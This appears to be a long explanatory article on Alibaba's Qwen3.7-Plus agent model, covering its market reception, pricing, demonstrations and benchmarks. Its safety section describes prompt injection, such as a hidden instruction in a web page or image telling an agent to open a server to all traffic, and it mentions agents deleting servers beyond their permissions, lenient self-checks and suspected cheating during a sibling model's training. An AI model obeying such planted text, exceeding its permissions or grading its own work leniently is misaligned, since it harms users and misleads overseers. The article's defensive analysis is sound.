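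Other Alibaba news was circulating at the same time. Parameter credited the rise mainly to Qwen3.7-Plus but also mentioned a six-year deal with UEFA, European football's governing body. The deal, which Alibaba Group (2026) announced on Friday 29 May, made Alibaba the exclusive AI, cloud and e-commerce partner of UEFA's men's club competitions from the 2027/28 season, and of Euro 2028. It is a weak explanation for a jump on Tuesday, because investors in Hong Kong had already had all of Monday to respond. Benzinga (2026) also reported an expanded AI partnership between Alibaba Cloud and the insurer Manulife Hong Kong.

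Parameter reported that Alibaba's New York shares rose more than 6% before the market opened, to $133.23. Each New York share represents eight Hong Kong shares, and eight shares at HK$130.90 were worth about $134. The New York price was therefore mostly catching up with Hong Kong's, and its rise doesn't establish what caused the gain. Benzinga attributed the day's gain to renewed interest in technology stocks and saw no clear cause specific to Alibaba. That doesn't fully explain the gain either, because the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite had gained only 0.37%.

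The launch probably gave investors one more reason to buy on a day when they were already buying Chinese technology shares. The reports don't support a more precise estimate of its effect.

### A growing cloud business and heavy spending

On 13 May, Alibaba reported that its cloud division's revenue for January to March was 41.6 billion yuan (about $6.0 billion) and that the division's sales to outside customers had grown 40% in a year. CIW's *Alibaba's AI cloud hits US$5B run rate* described this as the fastest growth among China's three major cloud providers.

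AI-related products brought in about 9 billion yuan of that revenue, an annual rate of 35.8 billion yuan (about $5.2 billion). AI revenue had more than doubled year on year in each of the past 11 quarters, and Alibaba Group expected it to make up more than half of the cloud division's sales to outside customers within about a year.

Paid access to models was still a small part of this business. Annual recurring revenue from it had passed 8 billion yuan, according to VectorShift, a software company that summarised the results, and Alibaba's target was 30 billion yuan by the end of the year. Model Studio had eight times as many customers as a year earlier, but Alibaba also needed them to use the models heavily. Qwen3.7-Plus suited that target because agents process many tokens and a mid-priced model makes such use easier to afford. Alibaba didn't publish a sales forecast for it.

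The growth was expensive. Adjusted EBITA, a measure of operating profit, fell 84% from a year earlier to 5.1 billion yuan, according to CIW. Free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for equipment and buildings, went from an inflow of 3.7 billion yuan to an outflow of 17.3 billion. VectorShift blamed spending on both AI and quick commerce, the one-hour delivery business in which Alibaba competes with Meituan.

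Alibaba's investment in AI and cloud infrastructure was likely to exceed the 380 billion yuan (about $55 billion) it had planned over three years, according to VectorShift. The company could afford this for some time. Quartr's *Alibaba Group (BABA) Q4 2026 earnings summary* reported a free cash outflow of 46.6 billion yuan for the full financial year, compared with 520.8 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments at the end of March.

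Alibaba was also making some of its own AI chips, which could reduce its costs and its dependence on outside suppliers. Alibaba Group said more than 100,000 of T-Head's Zhenwu processors were running in its public cloud. This figure doesn't show which chips ran Qwen3.7-Plus or whether Alibaba made a profit on each request.

### MiniMax M3, one day earlier

Qwen3.7-Plus had a close competitor from its first day. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the Shanghai AI company MiniMax dated the launch of its M3 model to 1 June. Shanghai and Beijing share a time zone, so the two launches probably did fall a day apart.

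The two models had similar specifications. M3 also accepts text, images and video, returns text and has a context window of a million tokens. MiniMax promoted it for coding, tool use and other agent tasks. M3 is a mixture of experts with about 428 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for each token. Digital Applied listed M3 as a text-only model and called Qwen3.7-Plus the only multimodal option among the cheap models it compared. SemiAnalysis and Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* (2026) both contradict this.

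The larger difference was in how customers could use them. Artificial Analysis reported that MiniMax planned to release M3's weights within about ten days, and expected M3 to become the leading open-weight model then. A company that wanted to keep its screenshots on its own computers could wait for M3, but Qwen3.7-Plus didn't offer that option. M3 was also slightly cheaper through MiniMax's API.

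The preview and the snapshot both came before M3's launch, so Alibaba can't have built Qwen3.7-Plus in response to it. Alibaba might have chosen the release date with M3 in mind, but there is no evidence that it did.

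## The model at release: inputs, reasoning, actions and price

Qwen3.7-Plus produces one reply per request. When an agent runs for hours, a framework is sending the model hundreds of requests in a row, most of them a little longer than the last. This long series of requests affects how well the model works and accounts for most of its cost.

### One cycle of the agent loop

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a web shop whose "Pay" button does nothing on narrow screens. The framework first combines its standing instructions, the developer's message, a screenshot of the page and a list of tools into a request. The tools let the model take actions such as clicking at a position, typing text or running a command. The screenshot is one item in the user's message, as the sample code in Alibaba Cloud's *Image and video understanding* shows.

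In thinking mode, the model reasons first. It might write that the button looks normal, that something transparent could be covering it, and that a click would test this. It then returns a tool call with the tool's name and input values, such as a click at 412 across and 880 down. The framework performs the click and adds the model's reply and a new screenshot to the history.

The API doesn't save the conversation between requests, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Multi-turn conversations*, so the framework has to resend this history each time. The history should include the model's reasoning. Qwen's *Thinking*, a developer guide written for slightly earlier models, warns that accuracy falls if a program returns a tool's result without the reasoning that led to the call. In the web shop, the model can learn from a second screenshot identical to the first if it can read that the click was a test,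 but without that note it may click again.

In the second cycle, the model might run a command that searches the shop's code for the button. In the third, it might edit a file, and in the fourth, reload the page and click again.

### When to click and when to type a command

Qwen3.7-Plus can mix clicks and commands without a special mode. Alibaba Cloud's specification lists function calling, the general mechanism for tool calls, so the model can choose between a click and a command whenever the framework offers both. If the framework has no terminal tool, the model can only work through the screen.

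Commands suit work that is repetitive or has to be exact. Renaming 200 product photos takes one command but several hundred clicks. If each click has a 98% chance of landing correctly and the agent never recovers from a miss, a 30-click task succeeds about 55% of the time. A failed command also usually returns an error message describing the problem, whereas a failed click may leave the screen unchanged.

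The screen is the better choice for tasks that have no command and for checking what a person would see. An automatic test of the web shop could find that the "Pay" button exists and is connected to the right code, but miss a cookie banner covering it, which a screenshot would show.

The two also differ in how much damage a mistake can do. A misplaced click often opens the wrong menu, although a click on "Pay" can spend money. A badly written delete command can empty a folder before the agent takes another screenshot. A cautiously designed framework therefore requires the user's approval before certain actions of either kind.

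### How much the model can read and write

Alibaba Cloud gives these limits for a single request:

| Limit | Tokens |
|---|---:|
| Context window | 1,000,000 |
| Input, thinking mode off | 991,808 |
| Input, thinking mode on | 983,616 |
| Reasoning | 262,144 |
| Output | 131,072 |

A request can't reach all of these limits at once. The largest input in thinking mode leaves 16,384 tokens of the context window for everything the model writes. The reasoning limit is twice the output limit, so reasoning evidently has its own allowance. If both count towards the window, a developer who wants room for the longest possible reasoning and answer can send at most 606,784 tokens. Most agent steps stay far below the output limit, since a click takes a few dozen tokens, but the limit matters more when the model writes a long program in one reply.

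Coverage from around the launch gave an output limit of 65,536 tokens, half the official 131,072. CloudPrice, a price comparison site, lists it as "64K". Alibaba may have raised the limit after the launch, or these sources may have confused the model with Qwen3.7-Max, for which Alibaba Cloud published a sample configuration with a maximum of 65,536. Developers should use the official figure.

They can also lower the limit on reasoning by setting a thinking budget. According to Qwen, when the model reaches that limit, it stops reasoning and answers immediately. A tight budget saves money, but the model may then act on a half-finished plan. The framework can also turn thinking mode on or off for each request.

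Large jobs also run into traffic limits. In Beijing, Alibaba Cloud allows 30,000 requests a minute to Qwen3.7-Plus but only 5 million tokens, which is enough for 98 calls of 51,000 tokens each. The dated snapshot, a version that won't change, has much lower limits of 600 requests and 1 million tokens a minute, or about 20 such calls.

### What preserve_thinking keeps

By default, the service discards any reasoning that the model wrote before the user's latest message. Suppose the agent has repaired the "Pay" button and the developer writes, "Check the basket page too." The history still contains the earlier messages, commands and screenshots, but not the reasoning that connected them. The model therefore has no record of why it replaced one repair with another, so it may investigate the same question again or return to the repair it rejected.

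According to Alibaba Cloud, the preserve_thinking setting keeps the reasoning from all earlier turns and is off by default. The Decoder reports that the Qwen team recommends it for agent tasks with Qwen3.7-Plus.

The effect of preserve_thinking can depend on whether each screenshot starts a new turn. If a framework returns screenshots as tool results, a 50-step task may contain only one user message, and the default setting keeps all of the model's reasoning. If a framework instead sends each screenshot as a new user message, as some might, the default would presumably discard the model's reasoning at every step, and preserve_thinking would make a large difference.

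Alibaba Cloud recommends keeping the full record of reasoning because it says this can make the model's decisions more consistent and, in many cases, lower total token use, since the model repeats less of its earlier thinking. The company didn't publish measurements for either effect.

The second reason won't hold for every task, because the framework resends the kept reasoning with each later request. An agent that writes 500 tokens of reasoning in each of 300 steps would accumulate 150,000 tokens, about a seventh of the context window. At Alibaba's list prices, a million tokens of reasoning cost $1.60 to write, $0.50 to store in a cache and $0.04 each time the model reads them back. After about 28 further calls, keeping a piece of reasoning has cost as much as writing it again. In a run of several hundred calls, the setting saves money only if the model would otherwise repeat itself often.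 It may still be worth paying for if it prevents mistakes.

Keeping old reasoning can also save money through caching. A cache can reuse a request only up to the first point where it differs from an earlier one. Removing old reasoning creates such a difference early in the history, so the service has to process everything after it again. Tencent Cloud's *Preserved Thinking*, which describes the same feature in a competing service, notes that keeping the reasoning leads to more cache hits. The same should apply to Alibaba's cache, which also matches requests from the beginning.

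### The OpenAI and Anthropic formats

Alibaba Cloud accepts requests in Anthropic's format and in both of OpenAI's, Chat Completions and Responses. The choice of format can change the bill by affecting caching. When the coding agents Claude Code, OpenClaw and OpenCode connect through the Anthropic format, they automatically mark the parts of a request that the service should cache, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Explicit Cache Best Practices*. A developer using Chat Completions has to add those markers or rely on a less predictable automatic cache.

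The formats don't cover everything that Qwen models can do. OpenAI's format has no field for preserve_thinking, so Alibaba's sample code sends it as an extra parameter. An existing program will work if a developer changes only its address, key and model name, but preserve_thinking will be off. According to the April guide, the thinking budget didn't work through the Responses format. Alibaba Cloud says the service's tool for finding similar images works only through that format. A developer who wants both features may have to combine two formats in one program.

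Compatibility means only that the framework and the model can exchange messages. Anthropic wrote Claude Code's instructions for its own models, and another model may follow them less well. Alibaba's promise of stable performance across frameworks therefore needs separate evidence.

### What Alibaba has not disclosed

Alibaba hasn't published Qwen3.7-Plus's parameter count, architecture or training data, and third-party descriptions contradict each other. Some call the model dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token, while others call it a mixture of experts. A mixture of experts is more plausible because the large Qwen3.5 model used that design and it keeps running costs down, but the Qwen team could have changed the design since Qwen3.5.

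The model's relationship to Qwen3.7-Max is also unclear. The Decoder describes Qwen3.7-Plus as built on top of the text-only Qwen3.7. Alibaba Cloud says only that the Plus model builds on the series' text abilities. This could mean that the Qwen team added vision to an existing text model or trained a separate, smaller model with similar methods. The price doesn't show which is right, since Alibaba can set it to win customers as well as to cover costs.

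Without this information, outsiders can't tell how much of any improvement came from a larger model rather than a better method.

### List prices

Alibaba Cloud publishes its prices in yuan. For Singapore, they correspond to these dollar prices per million tokens:

| Type of token | Up to 256,000 input tokens | Above 256,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Input | $0.40 | $1.20 |
| Output, including reasoning | $1.60 | $4.80 |
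| Input from the implicit cache | $0.08 | $0.24 |
| Writing to the explicit cache | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Reading from the explicit cache | $0.04 | $0.12 |

The higher prices apply to the whole request, not only to the part above the threshold, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*. A request with 256,000 input tokens costs about 10 cents before any output or discount, and one with 257,000 costs about 31 cents. An agent framework can therefore save a lot of money by summarising its history just before it reaches the threshold, even though the model could read almost four times as much.

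The two caches discount input that the service has recently processed. The implicit cache works automatically, but Alibaba Cloud's *Context Cache* doesn't guarantee that the cache will recognise repeated input. The explicit cache requires markers in the request. Storing a passage costs 25% more than normal input and reading it again costs 90% less, so caching saves money from the first reuse. The stored passage expires after five minutes without use, so an agent that waits ten minutes for a program to compile has to store it again at the higher price.

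Prices also depend on where the computing may take place. Under Alibaba Cloud's "Global" scope, the list price is about $0.28 for input and $1.10 for output, according to CometAPI. Customers who choose US scope pay the Singapore prices and use a separate version, described in Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.7-plus-us*, which lacks web search and structured output (replies that must follow a set data format). By late November 2026, Alibaba Cloud was offering a temporary 20% discount on Qwen3.7-Plus, but not on its dated snapshot.

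The Decoder gave the launch price as $0.40 for input and $2.40 for output. The input price is right, but the official output price is $1.60. The mistake probably came from Qwen3.5-Plus, which Alibaba Cloud listed at $0.40 and $2.40 in April. The Decoder also calculated that Qwen3.7-Plus was about three times cheaper than Qwen3.7-Max on output, but at the correct price it was 4.7 times cheaper.

Outside China, Qwen3.7-Plus was also cheaper than the model it replaced. Converted at the same rate, the Singapore prices for Qwen3.6-Plus are $0.50 for input and $3.00 for output. In Beijing, the output price fell by a third and the input price stayed the same. Customers there who mostly sent short requests could still pay less by staying with Qwen3.5-Plus. For requests of up to 128,000 tokens, it costs 0.8 yuan for input and 4.8 yuan for output, compared with 2 and 8 yuan for Qwen3.7-Plus.

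### What 1,000 calls would cost

An agent that makes 1,000 calls, each with 50,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, including reasoning, would use 50 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens. At Singapore prices and without caching, Qwen3.7-Plus would cost $20.00 for input and $1.60 for output, or $21.60. The higher output price reported by The Decoder would add only 80 cents, because input makes up more than 90% of the bill.

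Qwen3.7-Max costs $2.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, so the same calls would cost $132.50.

The savings from caching depend on how much of each request repeats an earlier one. The table assumes that 45,000 of the 50,000 input tokens in each request come from the cache and that the other 5,000 are new. With the explicit cache, the agent also stores the new tokens for the next request.

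| Caching | Qwen3.7-Plus | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | $21.60 | $132.50 |
| Implicit | $7.20 | $42.50 |
| Explicit | $5.90 | $34.38 |

The explicit cache cuts the cost of Qwen3.7-Plus by 73%. Plus costs about a sixth as much as Max in every row, so caching doesn't change the comparison between them. The price in the middle row may not have been available for Max at first, since Qwen added implicit caching to that model after its launch, according to an announcement reproduced by TraeAI.

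These totals are somewhat low. The history gains 5,000 tokens with each call, so the framework would have to shorten it regularly to keep it around 50,000. If it cut the history from 75,000 to 25,000 tokens every ten calls and cached the shorter version, the total for Qwen3.7-Plus with explicit caching would rise by about $1.15. The implicit cache may also match less of the input than assumed in the table. If it matched only half, the total would be $13.60 instead of $7.20.

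Reasoning could have a larger effect. If the model wrote 5,000 tokens per call instead of 1,000, the explicit total would more than double to $12.30, not counting any reasoning the agent kept for later calls. A model with low token prices can still be expensive if its reasoning is long, so independent testers measured Qwen3.7-Plus's token use and cost per task in the following months.

The price gap between the two models is smaller for long requests. Qwen3.7-Max has the same price at every length, while Qwen3.7-Plus triples in price above 256,000 input tokens. A call with 300,000 tokens of uncached input costs 36 cents on Plus and 75 cents on Max, so Max is about twice as expensive.

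Developers in China could also subscribe to Coding Plan for a flat rate. In August it cost 200 yuan (about $28) a month and allowed up to 90,000 requests to Qwen3.7-Plus and several other models, according to Alibaba Cloud. At Beijing's token prices, 200 yuan would pay for about 1,850 of the calls in this example without caching, or about 6,800 with the explicit cache. But the subscription covers only interactive coding tools such as Claude Code, so a company running its own automated agent has to pay by the token.

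## The release demonstrations: operating screens and building apps

In Alibaba's three main demonstrations, an agent running on Qwen3.7-Plus built an English-vocabulary app, copied the Stocks app from Apple's macOS, and bought a server through a web browser. In smaller examples, the model solved picture puzzles by writing code. If Alibaba's descriptions are accurate, the model completed each task at least once, but the descriptions include almost no information about how often it would succeed.

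On X, Qwen labelled the first two demonstrations "Multimodal Interactive Hybrid Agent" and the third "Browser Agent", according to PulseAugur's *Alibaba Qwen3.7-Plus shows multimodal and text performance gains*. The first two are presumably the app builds, which needed a command line as well as a screen, and the third is presumably the server purchase, which took place on web pages.

Agents that operate screens existed before Qwen3.7-Plus. As WinBuzzer's *Alibaba Pitches Qwen3.7-Plus as Computer-Use AI Agent* (2026) recounts, Anthropic introduced screen operation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, OpenAI followed with a browser agent called Operator in 2025, and Microsoft Research introduced its Fara1.5 browser models in May 2026. Alibaba's claim was broader, because it wanted one model to cover apps, terminals, coding and cloud administration.

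### The vocabulary app

According to The Decoder, the agent started with a requirements document, then generated the code, installed the app and wrote test cases. The document is useful in a run this long because the agent can reread it after the framework has shortened the history.

The agent then tested the app through its graphical interface. Like the screenshot of the web shop's covered "Pay" button, this testing can reveal faults that a script would miss, which the agent can then fix in the code. This part of the run best fits the term "hybrid agent".

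The agent also tested several scenarios in parallel and managed the app's versions itself. According to a condensed article from Alibaba Cloud's developer channel, the agent also updated the documentation and upgraded the app. An agent that plans the next version from outdated documentation may undo its own changes.

Alibaba reported that the run lasted more than 11 hours and produced over 10,000 lines of code in over 1,000 calls to the model. That averages about one call every 40 seconds and ten lines per call, so the agent probably used many of the calls for reading, testing and small corrections. The line count is a poor measure of quality because it may include test code or code that the agent later replaced, and a better-organised program might do the same job in fewer lines.

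If each call had a 99% chance of being right, the chance of getting 1,000 calls right in a row would be about 1 in 23,000. The agent almost certainly made mistakes, then corrected them or left some in the finished app. A list of its errors and repairs would help show which, but neither The Decoder nor Alibaba Cloud's article describes any.

They don't give the number of attempts either. If an agent completes a job like this only 20% of the time, a company that tries ten times still has an 89% chance of getting at least one success to show. Both accounts present the run as autonomous, but they don't reproduce the opening instructions or make clear whether anyone restarted the agent or answered its questions. They also don't name the agent framework or mention a release of the code or logs.

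Neither account gives the cost. At Singapore list prices, 1,000 calls of the size assumed in the earlier cost example would cost about $6 to $22, depending on caching. Very little of that would be for writing the app's code. At ten tokens per line, 10,000 lines would be 100,000 output tokens, which cost less than 25 cents.

Qwen3.7-Max's 35-hour run on a chip program, which Alibaba publicised in May, was stronger evidence than the vocabulary app, despite its own gaps. A script measured the speed of each version of the program, and Alibaba gave the same job to other models. The accounts of the vocabulary app include no comparable measurement and no attempt by a rival model.

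### The copy of the macOS Stocks app

The second agent operated the existing Stocks app to work out how its interface was organised, then wrote a new version in SwiftUI, Apple's system for describing app interfaces in code.

Operating the original matters because a single screenshot shows only the layout. The agent has to select another company to learn that the list controls the chart, and select another period to learn what the buttons above the chart do. It can then write code that responds to those choices in the same way.

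The agent connected the copy to an outside service that supplies live share prices, then compiled the code and launched the app. Many such services require a registered access key, so a person may have provided one in advance. The published accounts don't cover this.

Finally, the agent ran ten functional tests, and the app passed all of them. According to Alibaba Cloud, the tests included loading prices, switching between stocks, viewing different time periods, searching and filtering, and opening detailed panels.

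These tests only partly fit the task, which was to copy an existing app. They check whether the new app works, but it could pass all ten while looking little like Apple's. Side-by-side screenshots would help to judge its appearance. Testers could compare behaviour by carrying out the same tasks in both apps and recording every difference.

Stocks is also a well-known app, and programmers have published many tutorials on building similar ones. So Qwen3.7-Plus may have relied partly on code from its training data rather than on what was on the screen. Copying an unpublished app would better test its ability to read an unfamiliar interface.

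### Why passing its own tests is weak evidence

An agent that writes a program and its tests can make the same mistake in both. Suppose a user wants the vocabulary app to repeat missed words the next day, but the agent takes this to mean the next session. It writes code that repeats them in the next session and a test that checks for that, so the test passes even though the app is wrong.

Testing through the screen has a similar weakness, because the agent checks the screenshot for errors with the same vision it used to build the screen. If it overlooked a cut-off label the first time, it may well overlook it again.

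The agent also chooses what to test and how strictly to judge it. BestHub's *Exploring Qwen3.7-Max* describes a user's trial of the text-only sibling model in a long research, writing and video workflow. The user was mostly satisfied but listed "lenient self-checks" among the model's occasional failings, and considered them common in current agent workflows. This is one person's experience with a different model, but the Qwen team had also flagged suspected cheating, a more serious version of the problem, during Qwen3.7-Max's training.

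Ten tests are also very few. If a quarter of an app's features were broken, ten features picked independently at random would still all work about 6% of the time. Even ten passes from a random sample would therefore not rule out many faults, and the agent's tests were not a random sample. They covered the obvious features, which are the most likely to work.

Self-testing is still useful during a run because it lets the agent look for mistakes and repair them. Some of the checks in the Stocks demonstration were also outside the model's control. For example, the compiler, which turns code into a working program, rejects code that breaks the language's rules. For stronger evidence, someone else could write the tests before the run, hide them from the agent and repeat the whole job several times.

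### Buying and resizing a server in Chrome

The third demonstration used Qwen for Chrome, an extension that puts the model in a sidebar next to the web page. The user asked for the cheapest available virtual server, a rented share of a data-centre computer that the customer controls remotely.

Buying a server involves several decisions. According to The Decoder, the agent configured the server's image (a ready-made copy of an operating system and other software), storage and security groups (the rules that decide which network connections the server accepts). A storage mistake may only waste money, but a mistake in the security groups can expose the server to the whole internet.

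The agent also handled price changes and limited stock, according to Alibaba Cloud. These make the task harder than following a fixed list of clicks, since the cheapest server can sell out or change in price while the agent fills in the form. In a second task, the agent changed the server's capacity and carried out maintenance.

The published accounts mention the user's permission only once, when the extension switched into agent mode. Alibaba Cloud's article says the later resizing and maintenance happened "without user intervention". Both can be true if the user gave permission once and the agent then worked alone. The accounts don't show whether the user saw and approved the final price before the agent paid.

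That detail matters most when conditions change. A user might allow the agent to buy the cheapest server, expecting to pay $5 a month. If that server sells out and the next cheapest costs $20, buying it still follows the instruction, but the user might have said no. Resizing a server raises the same issue because it can increase the monthly bill and often requires a restart, which interrupts whatever the server is running. Asking the user to confirm each purchase or restart separately would add a few seconds and prevent most of these surprises.

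The choice of website also limits the evidence. Alibaba Cloud's article calls the server an "ECS" instance, Alibaba Cloud's own server product, so the agent was almost certainly working on an Alibaba site. The Qwen team could have practised on that site or trained the model on it. A test on a rival's cloud service, or on a page whose layout had just changed, would be fairer.

Neither account gives the price the agent paid or the alternatives it considered, so readers can't check that it found the cheapest option. Which option is cheapest may also depend on the region and on whether the customer pays by the hour or by the month. The accounts leave out the number of attempts, any failed purchases and the cost of running the model.

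### Turning picture puzzles into code

The smaller demonstrations included spot-the-difference pictures, jigsaws and mazes. The model wrote a program to solve each puzzle and ran it in a code interpreter, a tool that executes code and returns the result.

Spot-the-difference puzzles show why this helps. A typical Python solution first cuts the image into its two pictures and lines them up. It then calculates the difference in brightness between each point in one picture and the same point in the other. On the usual 0 to 255 scale, a point with a brightness of 200 on the left and 60 on the right gives a difference of 140. An unchanged point gives 0, or perhaps 2 or 3 because of image compression. The program discards points with differences below a threshold, such as 30, groups the remaining points that touch each other and draws a box around each group.

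The program compares every pixel, whereas a model relying on vision alone may miss a small change in a crowded picture. But the model still has to set up the comparison correctly. If it crops one picture a single pixel too far to the left, the program will report differences along almost every sharp edge, and the model has to recognise that the result makes no sense and correct the alignment.

Mazes allow a similar approach. The model can convert the picture into a grid of open and blocked squares, then run a standard search that checks every open square one step from the entrance, then every one two steps away, and so on until it reaches the exit. This finds a shortest route if the grid is correct.

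These examples are better evidence of programming and tool use than of sharp vision. They also depend on the puzzle having an exact rule, so subtracting brightness can't settle a question like which of two chairs in a photograph looks more comfortable. Alibaba Cloud's article gives no success rate for the puzzles and no examples that the model got wrong.

The model also answered questions about images using web search, turned images and videos into SVG files (drawings stored as text descriptions of shapes), and built interactive web pages from designs. A user can judge a drawing or a page layout at a glance, but faults in the code, such as a form that loses what a visitor typed, are harder to see.

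### Safeguards and safety testing

Alibaba's main launch texts contain very little about safety, even though the model can spend money and change running systems. Alibaba Cloud's English summary of the launch describes the model's abilities and its Vision Arena rank but doesn't mention a safety evaluation or safeguards. The condensed developer article doesn't mention them either.

Neither text mentions a system card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish system cards for their main models. Alibaba may have published one for Qwen3.7-Plus separately.

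There were at least two safeguards. Qwen for Chrome needs permission before it enters agent mode. Alibaba's Bailian platform also has built-in guardrails, separate from the model, that keep autonomous tools within preset limits, according to the website gmagazine. These limits may not cover every action. If a developer connects an outside framework, the platform could block a suspicious reply, but it couldn't reverse a click that the framework had already made.

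An important risk for this kind of agent is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. A web page might contain a line telling AI agents to open the server to all network traffic. A person would ignore it, but a model receives the page's text together with the user's request and may follow the page's instruction instead of the user's. Qwen3.7-Plus also reads screenshots, so the instruction could be in an image.

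A useful safety evaluation would place such instructions in many pages and report how often the model obeyed them. It could also measure how often the model exceeds its permissions when no attacker is involved, for example by deleting a server when the user asked only for lower costs. Without these figures, customers have to run the tests themselves or assume the model will sometimes do the wrong thing.

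The AI Track's *Alibaba Launches Qwen3.7-Plus With Vision, Video, and Agentic Tool Use* recommends clear permissions, logging, guardrails and human review for sensitive tasks. WinBuzzer argues that companies need evidence of how the model handles permissions, failures, audits and interface changes.

In the server example, a company could give the agent a separate account that can create one small server but can't delete anything or change the security groups. A person would approve the final price, and the framework would record each action with the screenshot that led to it. The restricted account is the most dependable of these measures because it works even if the model misunderstands the user or follows a hidden instruction. Restricting access is harder with a browser extension, which normally uses the user's own logged-in session and so may be able to do anything the user can do on that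 site.

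## The release benchmarks: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Chinese rivals

Alibaba published scores for Qwen3.7-Plus on about 40 benchmarks. It compared the model with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and on text tasks also with three Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Qwen3.7-Plus clearly led in finding things on a screen and operating a phone. It roughly matched the best of these rivals in terminal work, and trailed several of them in repairing software, calling tools and answering expert-level questions.

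The table shows the main results relayed by Digital Applied and *Qwen 3.7 Plus for Free*, a FindTube video transcript, along with Alibaba's published scores for Qwen3.6-Plus. The last column shows the highest score in these reports for another company's model. A dash means the reports give no figure.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen3.7-Plus | Qwen3.6-Plus | Highest listed rival |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
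| ScreenSpot Pro | Finding a target on a screenshot | 79.0 | 68.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 68.1 |
| AndroidWorld | Tasks on a phone | 81.0 | – | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 70.7 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Tasks on a desktop computer | 73.3 | – | GPT-5.4, 75.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks in a command line | 70.3 | 61.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 67.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 77.7 | 78.8 | Opus 4.6, 80.8 |
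| SWE-bench Pro | Harder software changes | 57.6 | – | Kimi K2.6, 59.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 90.3 | 90.4 | Opus 4.6, 91.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 34.7 | 28.8 | Opus 4.6, 40.0 |
| BabyVision | Basic visual skills | 64.7 | – | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55.9 |
| MRCR-v2, 128K | Recall from a long text | 91.7 | 85.9 | Opus 4.6, 84.0 |

Qwen3.7-Plus improved most over Qwen3.6-Plus on ScreenSpot Pro and Terminal-Bench, while its SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond scores fell slightly. Customers who used the older model only to fix bugs had little reason to expect better results from the new one, though it cost less outside China.

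### Finding a button on a screenshot

ScreenSpot Pro tests GUI grounding, which is only one part of operating a computer. Each of its 1,581 items gives the model a screenshot and a short instruction, and the model has to return the point where a person would click. The screenshots usually come from professional software, such as video editors or engineering programs, and the targets cover 0.07% of the screen on average.

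Suppose an item shows a photo editor on a 3,840 × 2,160 pixel display, with the instruction "hide the shadow layer". The target is a small eye icon next to that layer's name. The correct area is a box around the icon, from 3,412 to 3,444 pixels from the left edge of the display and from 188 to 220 pixels from the top.

The model gives positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000 in each direction and outputs (893, 95). The test script multiplies 893 by 3.84 and 95 by 2.16 to get a point 3,429 pixels across and 205 down. That point is inside the box, so the answer is correct. An answer of (899, 95) would land 3,452 pixels across, eight pixels past the box's right edge, and get no credit.

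To answer correctly, the model has to read the layer's name, identify the eye icon as the usual visibility control, and give a precise position. Qwen3.7-Plus answered 79.0% of the items correctly, or about 1,249, while Opus 4.6 scored 49.5%.

Image size may explain part of that gap. Anthropic's service shrank any image with a long side of more than 1,568 pixels before Opus 4.6 received it. In the photo editor example, the icon would have been at most 13 pixels wide instead of 32. This is a disadvantage for someone who sends whole screenshots, but a framework can avoid it by sending an enlarged crop.

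Such help can change the ranking. In December 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 86.3 for GPT-5.2 when the model could reason and use Python, which lets it crop and enlarge images. That is higher than the score of Qwen3.7-Plus and the 67.4 that Alibaba's comparison lists for the newer GPT-5.4. Google had also reported 72.7 for Gemini 3 Pro, more than the 68.1 that Alibaba lists for its successor. So Qwen3.7-Plus led under the conditions of Alibaba's table, but its rivals can score higher under other conditions.

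Digital Applied divided the ScreenSpot Pro score by the input price and got about 198 points per dollar for Qwen3.7-Plus. This measure isn't very useful, because a model that scored 10 and cost one cent per million input tokens would get 1,000 points per dollar even though its clicks would nearly always miss. Customers would learn more from the cost per completed task, including failed attempts.

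### Finishing a task on a phone or computer

AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, such as adding a contact or recording an expense, in 20 apps. The test randomises details such as names and dates, so a memorised sequence of taps will often fail. A script checks the phone's data at the end.

Qwen3.7-Plus scored 81.0, more than ten points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Decoder reported that it was also well ahead of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Phone buttons must be large enough for a finger, so this lead probably depends less on precise clicking than the lead on ScreenSpot Pro. The score is better evidence of how well the model does the tasks Alibaba promoted, because the model had to complete a whole sequence of actions.

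OSWorld-Verified works in a similar way on a desktop computer. gentic.news describes it as 369 tasks on a live Ubuntu Linux system, involving files, spreadsheets, creative programs and settings. A rebuild in July 2025 corrected more than 300 faults in the tasks. If a task is to add a total to a spreadsheet and save it under a new name, an agent that enters the right total but doesn't save the file fails.

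On OSWorld-Verified, GPT-5.4 scored 75.0 and Qwen3.7-Plus 73.3, although Qwen3.7-Plus had led by 11.6 points on ScreenSpot Pro, which tests finding targets on a screen. The difference between the two tests is even larger for Opus 4.6, which trailed Qwen3.7-Plus by 29.5 points on ScreenSpot Pro but by only 0.6 on OSWorld-Verified, where Anthropic had reported a score of 72.7. The condensed article from Alibaba Cloud's developer channel lists OSWorld-Verified among the tests on which Qwen3.7-Plus leads, but GPT-5.4's higher score contradicts this.

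On ScreenSpot Pro, Qwen3.7-Plus hit 79% of targets and GPT-5.4 hit 67.4%. Suppose a desktop task needs five clicks of similar difficulty, with one try at each, and that each click succeeds or fails independently. A model with Qwen3.7-Plus's hit rate would get all five right about 31% of the time (0.79⁵), more than twice as often as a model with GPT-5.4's rate, which would do so about 14% of the time (0.674⁵).

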